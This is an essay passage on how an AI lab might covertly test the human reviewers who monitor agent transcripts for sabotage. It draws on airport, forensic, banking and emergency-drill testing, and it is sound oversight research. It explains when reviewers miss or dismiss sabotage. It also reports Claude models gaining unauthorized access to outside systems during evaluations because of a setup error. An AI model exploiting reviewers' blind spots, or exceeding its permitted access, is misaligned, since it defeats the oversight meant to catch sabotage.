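Phishing tests distract people from their work, such as a nurse who is reading email to find out about shifts and patients. Spotting sabotage is the reviewer's job, so a staged transcript is closer to an ordinary piece of work. Reviewers will probably resent it less and read it more carefully than the nurse reads an email about vacation. They might also spend longer than ten seconds on the feedback, so the disappointing results for embedded training may not apply to them. But a reviewer who misses staged sabotage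 may take it harder than a nurse who clicks on a fake link, because the reviewer has failed at the main thing the lab employs them to do.

Staff also get real phishing emails all the time. Lain and colleagues relied on this to argue that their tests exposed people to no more risk than daily life. A lab can't make this argument if its reviewers have never seen an agent attempt serious sabotage. An attempt staged by the lab would then be the most alarming thing they had come across at work.

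A fake is also easier to hide among emails. Someone who receives 50 emails a day gets about 1,000 in a working month, so one test email a month is 0.1% of the total. Two staged transcripts a week would be nearly 4% of a lab's queue. People in announced phishing programs still get fooled, but that finding may not hold at a lab, where reviewers would see a test every week or so and have much more reason to keep the possibility of one in mind.

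Phishing tests and control evaluations differ most in how much one person's mistake matters. Lain and colleagues' participants reported only 9.4% of the test emails they received, yet the researchers concluded that reporting by staff worked well. If a real attacker sends the same email to 100 people who each have an independent 9.4% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about one in 20,000. Once someone reports it, the security team can delete it from everyone's inbox. At a lab, perhaps only one person reads a given transcript, and a reviewer who escalated 9.4% of sabotage would let the rest through. A lab that relies on a handful of reviewers therefore has a much stronger reason to measure how good each one is than a company does, because the company can defend itself against phishing without knowing how well any particular employee spots it.

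## Announced programs in which the test items stay hidden

Staff in the large phishing studies knew their employer tested them, and the fake emails still fooled many of them. Airports, crime laboratories and banks also test people who know a test may come but not when. These programs are the best available guide to whether an AI lab could announce its own program and still learn how well its reviewers work.

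### False weapons on the X-ray screen

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so many airports use *threat image projection*, software that adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed four years of results from a European airport where the software altered 2.9% of the images. The screeners knew about the system. When they saw something suspicious, they pressed a button and the system immediately showed whether the threat was a projection, so those who spotted a projected threat believed it was real for only a few seconds. They then examined the bag again without the projection. If the threat was not a projection, staff searched the bag or tested it for traces of explosives.

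The scores can have serious consequences. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain, and at many airports they can't go back to screening until they pass a test. Some airports also reward or penalize screeners according to their scores. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a similar system at American airports, where managers check the scores monthly and send low scorers for remedial training.

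Scoring one person fairly takes many images. Buser and colleagues measured the scores' *reliability*, the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, psychologists recommend at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. In the first six months of the study, reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 images per screener. By the last six months, most screeners scored so high that their scores differed little, so reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 images each, more than anyone saw.

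A standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test. If a test with reliability r₁ becomes k times as long, its new reliability is

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

If an AI lab divides two staged transcripts a week among five reviewers, each reviewer sees about ten in six months, a tenth as many items as the 100 images. With k = 0.1 and r₁ = 0.7, the reliability is about 0.19. If reviewers and transcripts vary roughly as much as screeners and images do, about four-fifths of the variation between the reviewers' scores would be luck. A lab that used these scores to decide who needs retraining would be choosing people largely by chance.

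Airports also hope that the images make screeners better at finding real threats, as extra targets did in some of the laboratory experiments on rare items. Hit rates at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had got to know the images. Each of the two types of X-ray machine drew on a library of about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced as few as a tenth of them a year. The average screener saw 345 projections every six months, or nearly 2,800 in all, so many must have been repeats. The system also gave no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles, so some of the rise could come from screeners flagging bags more readily.

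American airports might have provided a comparison, because software problems kept the projections switched off at some of them for long periods after the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) brought in new X-ray machines. But GAO found that the TSA's records were incomplete, and that the agency had not analyzed the scores nationally to see what might improve screeners' performance.

### Undercover testers with real objects

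The same European airport also recruited people to carry prohibited items through security. Its quality team chose each item and where to hide it, and discussed the outcome with the screeners afterward. In 1,184 baggage tests, screeners found 79% of the items. Their hit rate on projected images was higher, reaching about 90% during the study. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a screener who catches 90% of projected images would catch 90% of real threats.

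The two results were still related. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projections had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real object, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found this link in one dataset but not in another. Projected images seem to be a reasonable way to identify the better screeners if enough images are used, but a poor way to estimate how much gets through.

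Undercover tests also check work that the software can't test, such as pat-downs and bag searches. In the best-known American series, investigators from the Department of Homeland Security posed as passengers. ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures* reported that they got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 tests, and officials confirmed the figure in CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). One tester set off an alarm, but the screener who followed it up missed a fake bomb taped to the tester's back. The sample is small, but three catches in 70 tests would be hard to reconcile with a true detection rate above about 12%.

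Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* reports that the result was never supposed to become public and that the testers had no specialized background or training. The department's inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that November that his staff had tested eight airports, though press reports said dozens. He said the results were consistent and the failures lay in technology and procedures as well as human error (DHS OIG, 2015). The 96% failure rate therefore measures the performance of the whole checkpoint, not just the screeners' eyesight. The department ordered new procedures and further training for every screener. Two years later, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) again reported weaknesses in both the screeners' performance and their equipment.

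The TSA runs its own undercover tests, about 6,500 a year at the time of GAO's report. According to its web page *Covert Testing*, the tests are meant to find weaknesses in the system, not to catch individual officers' mistakes. Screeners may find that hard to believe, since US law requires anyone who fails a test to complete remedial training before returning to work. *Simulating for real* (2021) proposes a gentler approach, using covert drills mainly as training and letting screeners reflect on them afterward without fear of blame.

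The TSA also discovered that its tests were not very secret. Local staff organized them and recruited people to play passengers. In 2015 the agency hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and screeners generally did worse. Officials suspected that screeners had been recognizing the local testers. Staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had difficulty finding people the screeners didn't know, and one small airport resorted to new hires, the National Guard and the FBI. The earlier pass rates had probably been too high for some time, which the TSA confirmed only when outsiders repeated the tests.

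An AI lab with five reviewers would have even more trouble keeping its testers' work secret. An engineer who stages transcripts for nearby colleagues may give the test away by asking an odd question about the queue or showing interest in one case. The lab could check whether such leaks inflate its results by having an outside evaluator run an occasional round of tests.

### Disguised casework in Houston

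The Houston Forensic Science Center analyzes evidence, mostly for the city's police. It has publicized its testing program, explaining in a press release that analysts in five sections don't know whether a case is real or a test (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016). Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how it works. A separate Quality Division, which reports to the center's executives, prepares most of the test cases and knows the expected answers. Some section managers also know, because they make the firearms evidence or assign the cases. Police officers lend their names to the requests, and the Quality Division warns them in case an analyst calls.

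To make a staged case look ordinary, the staff who prepare it take a name from a fake-name website, an address from an online map and a case number from the police records system. They send the evidence through the police property room, where it gets a barcode like any other evidence. For drug cases they use real drugs that the police were about to destroy. For fingerprint cases they use the prints of staff volunteers, filed under aliases in the local database. They make these cases burglaries or other property crimes because examiners also search for prints from violent crimes in state and federal databases, where they would find the volunteers' real names. By 2018 the center was aiming for staged cases to make up 5% of each section's monthly casework.

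Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, analysts completed 901 of the 973 cases submitted. In 40 of these, firearms examiners knew that they were independently checking a colleague's work. Analysts recognized 51 of the other 861, or about 6%:

| Type of case | Completed | Recognized | Example of what gave a case away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol and drugs in blood or urine | 381 | 13 | Handwriting too neat for a police officer |
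| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | Two neighboring analysts got almost identical results |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | The evidence log named the Quality Division |
| Developing fingerprints | 34 | 3 | Prints where nobody would hold a crowbar |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | A gun from the laboratory's own collection |
| DNA, digital devices, audio and video | 30 | 0 | – |

Analysts who think they have spotted a test are expected to report it and explain why. They get a Starbucks gift card if they are right and pay $1 if they are wrong. One firearms examiner won by saying that a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. The Quality Division uses the analysts' explanations to improve its disguises, for example by writing messily or with the wrong hand.

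The center judged all 901 results satisfactory. Any unexpected findings came from mistakes by the people who prepared the cases. In one case, they had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both. The tests also exposed two weaknesses in procedure. An analyst made an incomplete copy of a phone's text messages, and the center rewrote its instructions. In a drug case, both a supervisor and an analyst overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, and the center added a third check.

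This record is less impressive than it looks because the center's standard for a satisfactory result was sometimes generous. When a fingerprint search produced no match, for example, the center accepted the result as long as the right person was not on the list of candidates. *Blind testing in firearms* (2022) gives fuller results for the firearms section. Examiners made no outright errors in 51 cases, but they answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons where the true answer was a match or an exclusion. Those answers may reflect sensible caution or a failure to notice usable evidence, depending on the quality of the evidence. An AI lab should decide before its first test whether a reviewer who marks a sabotaged transcript "unclear" has caught the sabotage.

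Small samples are also a problem. The 25 disguised firearms cases from the first three years produced no errors, but by the formula for a perfect score, the true error rate could still be as high as 11%. The blood tests provide much better evidence. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports 317 staged cases, 89 of which contained no alcohol, so the center could also check for false positives.

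The 40 known checks are also worth copying. A second firearms examiner looked at the same evidence without seeing the first one's conclusion. The examiners initially disagreed in eight cases and resolved all of them through discussion. An AI lab could similarly have a second reviewer read some transcripts without knowing the first one's decision. This would require no deception, and frequent disagreement would show that the outcome depends too much on who reads the transcript.

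### A staged attack on a bank

European banks undergo a much larger kind of covert test, in which hired hackers, called a *red team*, attack a bank's working systems using intelligence about the criminals most likely to target it. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) is a guide to these tests. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) explains that the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, requires significant banks to undergo them at least every three years. Anyone at such a bank can therefore work out that a test is coming, but not which month it will happen or what route the attackers will take.

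Only a small control team inside the bank knows when the test is under way. Everyone else is kept unaware, including the staff who watch for intrusions. The control team works with a test manager from the supervising authority, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) covers who should belong to the team, how they should manage escalations and what they must keep confidential. The red team spends at least 12 weeks trying to break in. It may trick employees, for example with a phishing email, but it may not blackmail, threaten or bribe them.

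Allowing simulated phishing emails but not simulated threats is sensible, because an employee who falls for a phishing email has made a mistake at work, whereas one threatened by a stranger may fear for their family. The same rule would suit an AI lab, which shouldn't stage a transcript of an agent collecting private information about the reviewer who is reading it.

The defenders learn the truth after the attack ends. They write their own account of what they noticed, then go through the whole operation step by step with the attackers. The industry calls this *purple teaming* because it mixes the red team with the defending blue team. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) allows the two sides to work together earlier only as a last resort, when the test would otherwise end prematurely, and only if the control team proposes it and the test manager agrees. Defenders who detect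 an early intrusion may therefore believe it is real for weeks, far longer than a screener believes a projected bomb is real.

The ECB presents the tests as a way for a bank to learn its strengths and weaknesses, and there is no pass or fail result. The bank then draws up a plan to fix what the attackers found. Banks don't publish the findings, so outsiders have nothing like Houston's 901 results to help them judge how well the banks' defenders perform.

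The replay, in which the tester and reviewer go back through the staged transcript using the notes the reviewer made at the time, is the part most useful to an AI lab because it shows far more than whether the reviewer caught the problem. Suppose the transcript contains six signs of a problem. The replay can show that the reviewer saw four, explained away three of those, and never reached the page with the other two. A lab that can stage only 50 or 100 cases a year would learn more from 50 replays than from a catch rate with a wide margin of error. The replay would also serve as the debriefing.

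### How much announcing the program costs

None of these organizations has compared an announced program with a completely secret one, so nobody knows how much announcing a program inflates the results. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which crime laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones. But analysts in that study either knew a sample was a test or thought it was real, so the study can't show what happens when they know only that some unidentified sample is a test.

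The other evidence suggests that announcing a program can have little effect on test results. American screeners knew that undercover testing was routine, and in 2015 they still let through nearly everything the investigators carried. Houston's analysts knew about their program and had a reward for spotting its cases, yet they failed to recognize 94% of them. At the 40 airports where the contractor repeated the TSA's tests, the screeners knew about the program both times but did better when they could recognize the tester. Leaks about particular tests probably inflated the scores, rather than general knowledge that tests took place.

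An AI lab may lose more than these organizations do. Its reviewers read few enough transcripts to treat each one as a possible test, but the larger difference is that real sabotage is probably rare. Houston stages about 5% of its casework, slightly more than the 4% that two staged transcripts a week would make up at a lab. But most drug samples that reach a crime laboratory contain drugs, so a staged sample of cocaine doesn't stand out. At an AI lab, the sabotage itself may give the test away. Suppose one in 10,000 of the real transcripts in the queue contains serious sabotage. In a typical week, the reviewers would read two staged cases and, on average, 0.005 real ones. A reviewer who knew about the program and found clear sabotage would be right to think it 400 times more likely to be staged than real.

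Better disguises won't change the ratio of staged to real sabotage. The test is still useful, because reviewers have to notice sabotage before they can conclude that it is probably staged, and noticing is most of what the lab wants to measure. But the test is a poor guide to what reviewers would do after noticing real sabotage. A reviewer who is almost sure that a case is staged can escalate it without worrying about raising a false alarm, accusing a colleague's agent or stopping important work. If reviewers hesitate over real cases for those reasons, an announced program won't reveal that.

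A secret program would have the same weakness after its first few debriefings, because reviewers would then know about it. So by announcing its program, the lab mostly gives up a few weeks of unsuspecting reviewers, and it doesn't have to let them assume that everything in the queue is real.

### Spotting tests instead of threats

Staff can also recognize staged items by flaws unrelated to the threat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the false weapon appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle to neatly packed belongings. Others showed something no terrorist would do, like leaving a gun on top of a small purse.

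Nearly all the faulty images were in trays of loose items, where 65% of the images looked wrong, compared with 8% of those in bags. Airports could therefore project more of the weapons into bags, but Riz à Porta and colleagues advise against leaving the trays out altogether, because screeners might stop paying attention to them. A lab that found it easier to fake one kind of agent task than another would face the same choice.

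Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of for weapons. There are some signs of this, since screeners caught more projections than real objects and their scores rose over the years in which they kept seeing the same images. But Buser and colleagues found that scores on the projections predicted fairly well who would find real objects, which would be unlikely if screeners had mainly been looking for flaws. Perhaps careful people are simply better at both. The evidence suggests that flawed images make scores too high, but not that screeners have learned to find fakes instead of weapons.

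Undercover tests guard against another bad habit. Buser and colleagues point out that screeners who only see projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that nothing was projected. Frequent tests with real objects remind them that a suspicious shape can be real.

Immediate feedback probably makes the fakes easier to learn, because each time reviewers catch one, they get confirmation of what a fake looks like. A lab should debrief its reviewers promptly, but this will also teach them to spot fakes. After a dozen debriefings they may know one tester's habits, such as always naming the same project or making the harmless parts of the transcript too tidy. The lab can have several people write the staged cases and retire each case after use. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked experienced people to rate their cases for realism, and a lab can do the same with staff from outside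 the review team. The TSA's testers switch to harder methods once officers begin to discover the old ones consistently.

People who see through a test often keep quiet about it. Houston's gift card gives them a reason to speak up, though Hundl and colleagues admit that it also made analysts hyperaware of the program. If the card is worth $10 and a wrong guess costs $1, guessing is profitable on average whenever the chance that a case is staged exceeds about 9%. With 5% of cases staged, random guessing loses an average of 45 cents per guess, but even a slight suspicion can make a guess worthwhile. A lab that copied the scheme should keep the prize small, or its reviewers might spend their time looking for the tester's mistakes.

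Reviewers should have to submit their decision on a transcript before they can report that they suspect it was staged. Otherwise, they might report a suspected test instead of escalating the case. The lab should also tell them to handle a suspected test exactly as they would a real case.

Those reports would let the lab correct its results. Suppose reviewers catch 42 of 52 staged transcripts in a year, or 81%, and say afterward that they had suspected 12 of the 52, all of which they caught. Among the 40 they did not suspect, they caught 30, or 75%. The 75% is probably closer to their catch rate for real sabotage, but it may be too low. Reviewers can hardly suspect staged sabotage in a transcript where they noticed none, so excluding the suspected cases removes only catches. The lab should publish both rates.

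The lab should also check how often reviewers suspect that real transcripts are tests, using the same d′ measure it uses for distinguishing sabotage from harmless work. If reviewers suspect 25% of the staged transcripts and 20% of comparable real ones, d′ is only 0.17, and they are mostly guessing. If they suspect 25% of the staged transcripts and 1% of the real ones, d′ is 1.65, and something is revealing which transcripts are staged. The comparison must use real transcripts that looked alarming enough to escalate, since reviewers would have no reason to suspect routine ones. Otherwise, the lab might conclude that its tests were poorly disguised when reviewers had only recognized sabotage and suspected a test because real sabotage is rare.

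## Tests mistaken for emergencies and emergencies mistaken for tests

A reviewer who assumes that an alarming transcript is only a test may be slow to act on real sabotage. People who mistake a test for an emergency can also cause serious harm by responding in ways the tester didn't plan for. Drills in Hawaii and Michigan went badly wrong in this way.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

On the morning of January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning that a ballistic missile was approaching, ending with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the US alert system, and traces the alert to a drill at the state's Emergency Management Agency. The agency regularly ran this drill without warning its staff, to make it more realistic. That morning the night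 supervisor decided to run it during the 8 a.m. handover, when the day shift would find it hard to respond. The day supervisor knew that a drill was coming but thought it was for the departing night shift, and so was not there to supervise.

At 8:05, the night supervisor phoned the day shift, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise," but the text in between was for a real attack and included the sentence "This is not a drill." The other officers on duty realized it was an exercise. The officer at the alert terminal later reported hearing "This is not a drill" but not "exercise." At 8:07, this officer picked the live alert from a menu that mixed live and test messages, and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt.

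The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so it could not rule out that he had known about the drill and chosen the wrong message by accident. But *Hawaii Fires Man Who Sent Out False Missile Alert* (Civil Beat, 2018) reports that the state investigation found he had confused drills with real threats at least twice before.

The agency did not send a correction to phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert, although its director told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false. At 8:12, staff stopped the alert from spreading further, but this did not remove it from phones or send an all-clear. They posted a correction on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20, which the governor did not repeat until 8:24 because he didn't know his Twitter password. Nobody had planned for a false alert, so before staff could send the correction to phones, they had to work out which kind of message to use, call the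 federal emergency agency and write the text.

The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay. According to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018), the Hawaii agency had run six missile drills in the previous eight days, far more than is normal, and the FCC thought that the frequent drills and weak safeguards together had made a false alert more likely.

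### The Hawthorn Center drill

On December 21, 2022, a loudspeaker announcement at the Hawthorn Center, a state psychiatric hospital for children near Detroit, said that two men with AR-15 rifles were in the building and had fired shots. It was a drill, but unlike the Hawaii recording, which included the word "exercise," the announcement gave no hint of this. Michigan Public's *Parents and employees sue after surprise active-shooter drill* (2023) reports that about 50 patients and 200 staff were there on a typical day. Staff and patients barricaded doors and armed themselves with hairbrushes and hot coffee. Some texted their families what they thought might be their last messages.

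Others called 911. Nobody had told the police about the drill either, so 22 officers from four agencies rushed to the hospital with rifles and body armor. NCJA's *Unannounced Active Shooter Drill Caused Trauma, Michigan Suit Says* notes that seeing the officers convinced employees that the attack was real. People stayed barricaded for nearly an hour. The response to a false alarm could also make it more believable at an AI lab. An engineer who doubts a Slack report of sabotage may start to believe it after seeing colleagues shut down agents.

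The drill also endangered the people who helped run it. Brandon Woodruff, a laborer at the hospital, had orders to walk through the building as one of the intruders. According to his lawsuit, described in ClickOnDetroit's *Employee held at gunpoint during unannounced active shooter drill* (2023), his first child was due soon and he feared losing his job if he refused. He did not know that nobody had warned the people inside. When armed police ordered him to the ground, he used his smartwatch to call his wife so she would hear his last moments if they shot him. They kept him in handcuffs for at least half an hour.

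Hospital staff and patients' parents sued, and in October 2024 a judge approved a $13 million settlement (White, *$13M settlement approved in unannounced active shooter drill at Mich. psychiatric hospital*, Associated Press). Each of the 50 children was to receive about $60,000, and 90 staff an average of more than $50,000. The state did not admit wrongdoing. Its internal investigation had found too little evidence that any staff member had broken a rule (ClickOnDetroit, *Emails give insight into response after active shooter drill*, 2023). Yet the state had said that its procedures required hospitals to notify local emergency services of drills. A written policy is evidently not enough unless someone must confirm before the test starts that emergency services have been notified.

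A staged transcript won't make a reviewer fear for their life, so the harm at Hawthorn is a poor guide to how much harm a lab might do. How the drill got out of control is more relevant. The organizers had thought about the people they were testing but not about who those people would call.

### Telling responders to ignore the alarm

Warning the police would have been the obvious fix for Hawthorn, but a badly worded warning can also be dangerous. In a lawsuit over a 2013 school drill, reported by Courthouse News, a teacher said that the school district had told the sheriff's office about the drill so that police would not respond to emergency calls. According to the trade publication McKnight's, a nursing home worker whom a police officer took hostage in a drill alleged that a colleague called 911, but police had been told to ignore calls from the building. If these accounts are right, someone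 who reported a real attack during either drill might have got no help.

AI models have already carried out real attacks during what were meant to be tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only when it came across more transcripts in August. The incidents resulted from setup errors, and there is no sign that a reviewer had read the transcripts and dismissed them. But a reviewer who had read one at the time could easily have believed that the attack was simulated.

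### When almost every alarming case is staged

Frequent testing can make a reviewer doubt real sabotage even if nobody has mislabeled anything. A lab that stages two cases a week stages 208 in two years. If one real case also occurs in that time, and all 209 look equally genuine, the share that is real is 1/209, or about 0.5%. In general, with *r* real cases and *s* staged ones a year, the share is

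r / (r + s)

The table assumes one real case every two years, so *r* is 0.5. The last column shows how long the lab would take to stage 59 cases, the number reviewers must catch without a miss to show that their miss rate is probably below 5%.

| Staged cases | Share of genuine-looking cases that are real | Time to stage 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Two a week | 0.5% | 7 months |
| One a week | 1% | 14 months |
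| One a month | 4% | 5 years |
| One a quarter | 11% | 15 years |

Testing less often helps, but not enough. Even with one test a month, 24 out of 25 cases that look genuine are staged, and the lab needs five years to get a useful result.

The calculation leaves out harmless transcripts that look like sabotage. If these are common, reviewers are already used to false alarms, and staged cases add less to the problem. If reviewers saw a convincing false alarm every two months, or 12 in two years, one alarming case in 13 (about 8%) would be real without any testing. Two staged cases a week would reduce that to one in 221, still about 0.5%, making real cases 17 times rarer among the alarming ones.

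Suppose a conscientious reviewer finds what looks like clear sabotage at 11 p.m. and can either wake the incident lead or wait until morning. Waiting does no harm if the case is staged, so always waiting would be right 208 times out of 209. If five reviewers share the work, each will meet a real case about once in ten years. Most would probably change jobs before then, and every debriefing they attended would have shown that the case could have waited.

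The reviewer could instead weigh up the costs. If *p* is the chance that the case is real, *L* the loss that acting at once would prevent and *C* the cost of acting on a fake, then acting at once is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

*L* must be more than 208 times *C* with two staged cases a week, but only more than 24 times *C* with one a month. Serious sabotage might well cause enough damage to pass either threshold. But the reviewer bears much of *C*, such as a bad night and an annoyed colleague, while the lab and perhaps the public bear nearly all of *L*.

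Reviewers need to be able to ask someone who knows whether a case is staged, because reading more carefully doesn't solve this either. If a reviewer notices a detail that is ten times as common in real sabotage as in staged sabotage, the chance that the case is real rises only from 0.5% to about 5%.

### Checking a case and ending the test

The simplest remedy is a rule that reviewers treat every case as real until a named person confirms it is staged. They may still suspect a test, but they no longer have to decide whether to act on the suspicion. The rule has to cover their colleagues as well, or an engineer may tell a reviewer not to bother the incident lead because it's bound to be another test. The lab should also thank reviewers who call at midnight about a staged case and give them equivalent time off, since otherwise it punishes them for following the rule.

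The named person needs a reliable way to check whether a transcript is staged. The tester's private log can serve as a register if the tester enters each staged transcript under an exact identifier before planting it. A description such as "agent deletes test results" isn't enough, because a real agent might do the same thing that week. The lab should keep the register where its agents can neither read nor change it. Even an imperfect register is very useful. If testers forget to enter 1% of staged cases, a case missing from the register has about a 33% chance of being real, compared with 0.5% before anyone checked.

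The check has to come after the reviewer's decision, or it would give away the test. Airport software that projects false threats does this within seconds. A lab could do it within minutes if it set up a small control team, as banks do, and kept one member on call whenever an unread staged transcript was in the queue. If nobody can cover a weekend, the tester should remove any unread staged transcripts on Friday. The tester should also remove them as soon as a real incident begins, so that the people handling it don't have to sort real reports from staged ones.

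Everyone on the control team needs the same written details of what the tester has staged, for whom and for how long. In Hawaii, the night supervisor passed on the plan verbally, minutes before the drill. The day supervisor knew about the drill but did not prevent the mistake.

The lab also needs to decide in advance where a test ends. A sensible point is when the reviewer escalates, before anyone stops a training run, cuts off other teams' agents or accuses an engineer. The report would go first to the control team, which would either end the test or pass the report on as real. If nobody on the team answers within, say, ten minutes, the report should go through automatically as real. That risks an unnecessary response to a test, but otherwise a real report could sit unread because the person on call is asleep.

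Hawaii's main remedy was to require two officers to approve every alert. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that this would have prevented the false alert, since only one officer had believed the threat was real. A second signature would be less useful at a lab, because a good staged transcript would probably fool the second reviewer too. The second person therefore needs access to the register. For speed, the lab could still let one reviewer suspend a single agent without a second approval. The tester can make a mistaken suspension harmless by attributing the staged transcript to an agent that has already finished its work.

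Anyone outside the lab who might be called in, such as a cloud provider or an embedded evaluator, should know how to reach the control team. The lab should ask them to check each report with the team, and never tell them to ignore reports for a day.

The FCC also advised agencies not to say "this is not a drill" during drills. A lab should follow the same rule. If the incident lead ever uses those words in a test, the lab will have no way left to tell staff that an emergency is real, and reviewers who already distrust it because of earlier deceptions will be even harder to convince. The lab can save the phrase for cases that the control team has confirmed are real. That check comes after the reviewer has made a decision, so a reviewer who hasn't heard the phrase while deciding can't conclude that the case is a test.

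Finally, the lab should write its correction before the test. Hawaii's agency now keeps a template for this, and the FCC wants corrections sent through the same systems as the false alert. At a lab, that means replying in the Slack thread where the report appeared and contacting anyone who forwarded it.

### If a reviewer halts real work

Suppose the safeguards fail and a reviewer gets a training run stopped over a staged transcript. If the run uses 10,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each, a six-hour halt wastes $180,000 of computing. The lab may lose more if staff cut off agents that other teams depend on, or if investigating the fake takes people away from a real problem. Staff might also delete files or change a model's training in response to something that never happened.

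Even a reliable process will fail occasionally if the lab tests often. With two staged cases a week and a catch rate of 80%, reviewers escalate about 83 staged cases a year. If the control team fails to stop 1% of these escalations in time, the chance of at least one unnecessary response within the year is 57% (1 − 0.99⁸³).

Blaming the reviewer would do the most lasting damage. Someone who stops an expensive run on evidence that a tester made convincing has done what the lab needs its reviewers to do. If a manager complains about the bill, other reviewers will remember it the next time they see something alarming. Whoever approved the test should bear the cost, and should consider the risk of such a halt when deciding whether to run it.

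Ending every test at escalation protects real work, but it means the lab can't learn whether staff would stop a run or how long they would take. GovAI recommends that labs report the time between an attack and its detection. A staged case can measure that delay up to the reviewer's report, and the lab can time the rest of the response in an openly marked drill, using a practice copy of the controls. The lab still wouldn't know whether someone would hesitate to stop a real run, but after what happened in Hawaii and Michigan, I don't think it should try to find out by making staff believe an emergency is real and letting them shut things down.

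## Four sets of rules applied to one test at an AI lab

Suppose five reviewers at a lab together read about 50 real transcripts a week. For 30 weeks, a tester adds two staged transcripts a week, each containing sabotage that a reviewer clearly should escalate. The reviewers would then see 60 staged transcripts among about 1,500 real ones, just enough for a useful estimate of the team's miss rate. The lab could run this test under any of four sets of rules.

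| | No deception | Management discretion | Ethics review | Announced program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers know | Which transcripts are exercises, but not which exercises contain sabotage | At most, that the company tests its security | That they have agreed to be misled at some point | That some transcripts each week are staged, but not which |
| Who approves | The team's manager | The head of safety or security | A committee with outside members | The head of safety and an outsider, once for the whole program |
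| What the lab measures | Hits and false alarms on marked exercises | Hits and false alarms in the real queue | The same, for reviewers who consent | The same, and how often reviewers suspect a test |
| Who sees individual results | The reviewer and the manager | Anyone management chooses | The researchers | The reviewer and an outside evaluator |
| Who already works this way | AI safety teams that run auditing games | Companies that test their own security | Universities | Airports, Houston's crime laboratory, European banks |

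The bottom row lists existing practice for each general approach, but all four sets of rules are proposals when applied to testing reviewers at an AI lab. The version without deception also needs 60 harmless exercises, because otherwise the marking would reveal the answer.

### What each version would report

The rules affect the result as well as the reviewers. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of sabotage when they aren't thinking about a test, 80% when they know that some transcripts are staged, and 90% when a transcript is marked as an exercise. They would then catch 54 out of 60 in the honest test and 48 out of 60 in the announced program.

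Under management discretion, the result depends on when the lab debriefs people. With prompt debriefing, the secret might last four weeks. Reviewers would catch 70% of the first eight staged transcripts and 80% of the other 52, or about 47 in all. Misleading staff about the whole queue would have changed the result by one transcript.

To measure the true 70%, the lab would have to keep the program secret for all 30 weeks. In that time reviewers would escalate 42 staged transcripts, and the lab would have to hide the truth after each one. Even then, 60 transcripts are too few to reliably distinguish the two rates. Catching 42 is consistent with a true catch rate of 57% to 80%, and catching 48 is consistent with 68% to 88%.

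The test would probably produce a similar figure under ethics review and under the announced program, though nobody has compared the two. Reviewers who have agreed to be misled also know that a test is coming.

### The case for each

The honest test gives the lab an upper limit on the share of cases reviewers catch in ordinary work. The lab can plan for a lower rate without knowing exactly how much lower it is, for example by having a second person read every transcript. Two readers who each caught 70% would together catch 91% if their mistakes were independent, though in practice they would tend to miss some of the same cases. Nobody has to keep a secret register or wonder whether an alarm is real. The danger is that the lab will quote the 90% as if it were the rate in ordinary work.

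Managers who want discretion can point out that employers check expense claims and test door locks without a committee's approval. A head of safety knows which kinds of sabotage are plausible this month, can test reviewers in the week a new agent arrives, and has to deal with any resentment afterward. This is a good argument for a plain staged transcript, but under these rules nobody is responsible for refusing a test. A tester who wants a more realistic result will suggest a cover story, and later perhaps a staged emergency, and each step will look small to someone who already approved the last one. Managers who see individual results may also let them affect appraisals, even if they promised not to.

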